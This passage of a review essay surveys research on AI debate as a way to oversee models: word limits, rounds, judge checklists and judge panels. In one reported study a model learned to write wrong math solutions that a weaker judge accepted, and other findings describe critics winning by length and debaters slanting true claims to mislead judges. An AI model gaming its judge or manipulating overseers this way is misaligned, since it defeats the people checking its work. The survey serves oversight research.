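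Word limits have the best experimental support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7% rather than 72.6%). But in early trials without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic sometimes needs more room to explain a subtle error.

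The evidence is mixed on how many replies a debate needs. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further replies added nothing measurable. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, adding a round in which the first debater answered the critic made up for it. Further replies may matter more while a model is still learning which bad arguments the judge will accept.

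Other proposals aim to improve the judge. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. In their study, people who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for the others. Those people may have been more careful readers, so researchers still need to test whether a checklist would help the rest.

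A panel can also judge a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several human judges and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%. Discussion among the judges brought no further improvement. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than smaller ones, and in panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models did not have this problem.

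Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says. This is sensible, but the tests require questions with known answers, and people mostly want AI debates for questions whose answers aren't known. Holland and colleagues would limit slanted selections of true claims by having the opposing debater look for small distortions that persist over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and protects only against the kind of manipulation in their model.

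The "reasonable parrots" of Musi and colleagues would only raise questions rather than try to win the debate. This suits someone who is still making up her mind. But a debater who wants to win has a reason to keep looking for the one bad step in an opponent's argument, and a system that isn't trying to win may stop sooner.
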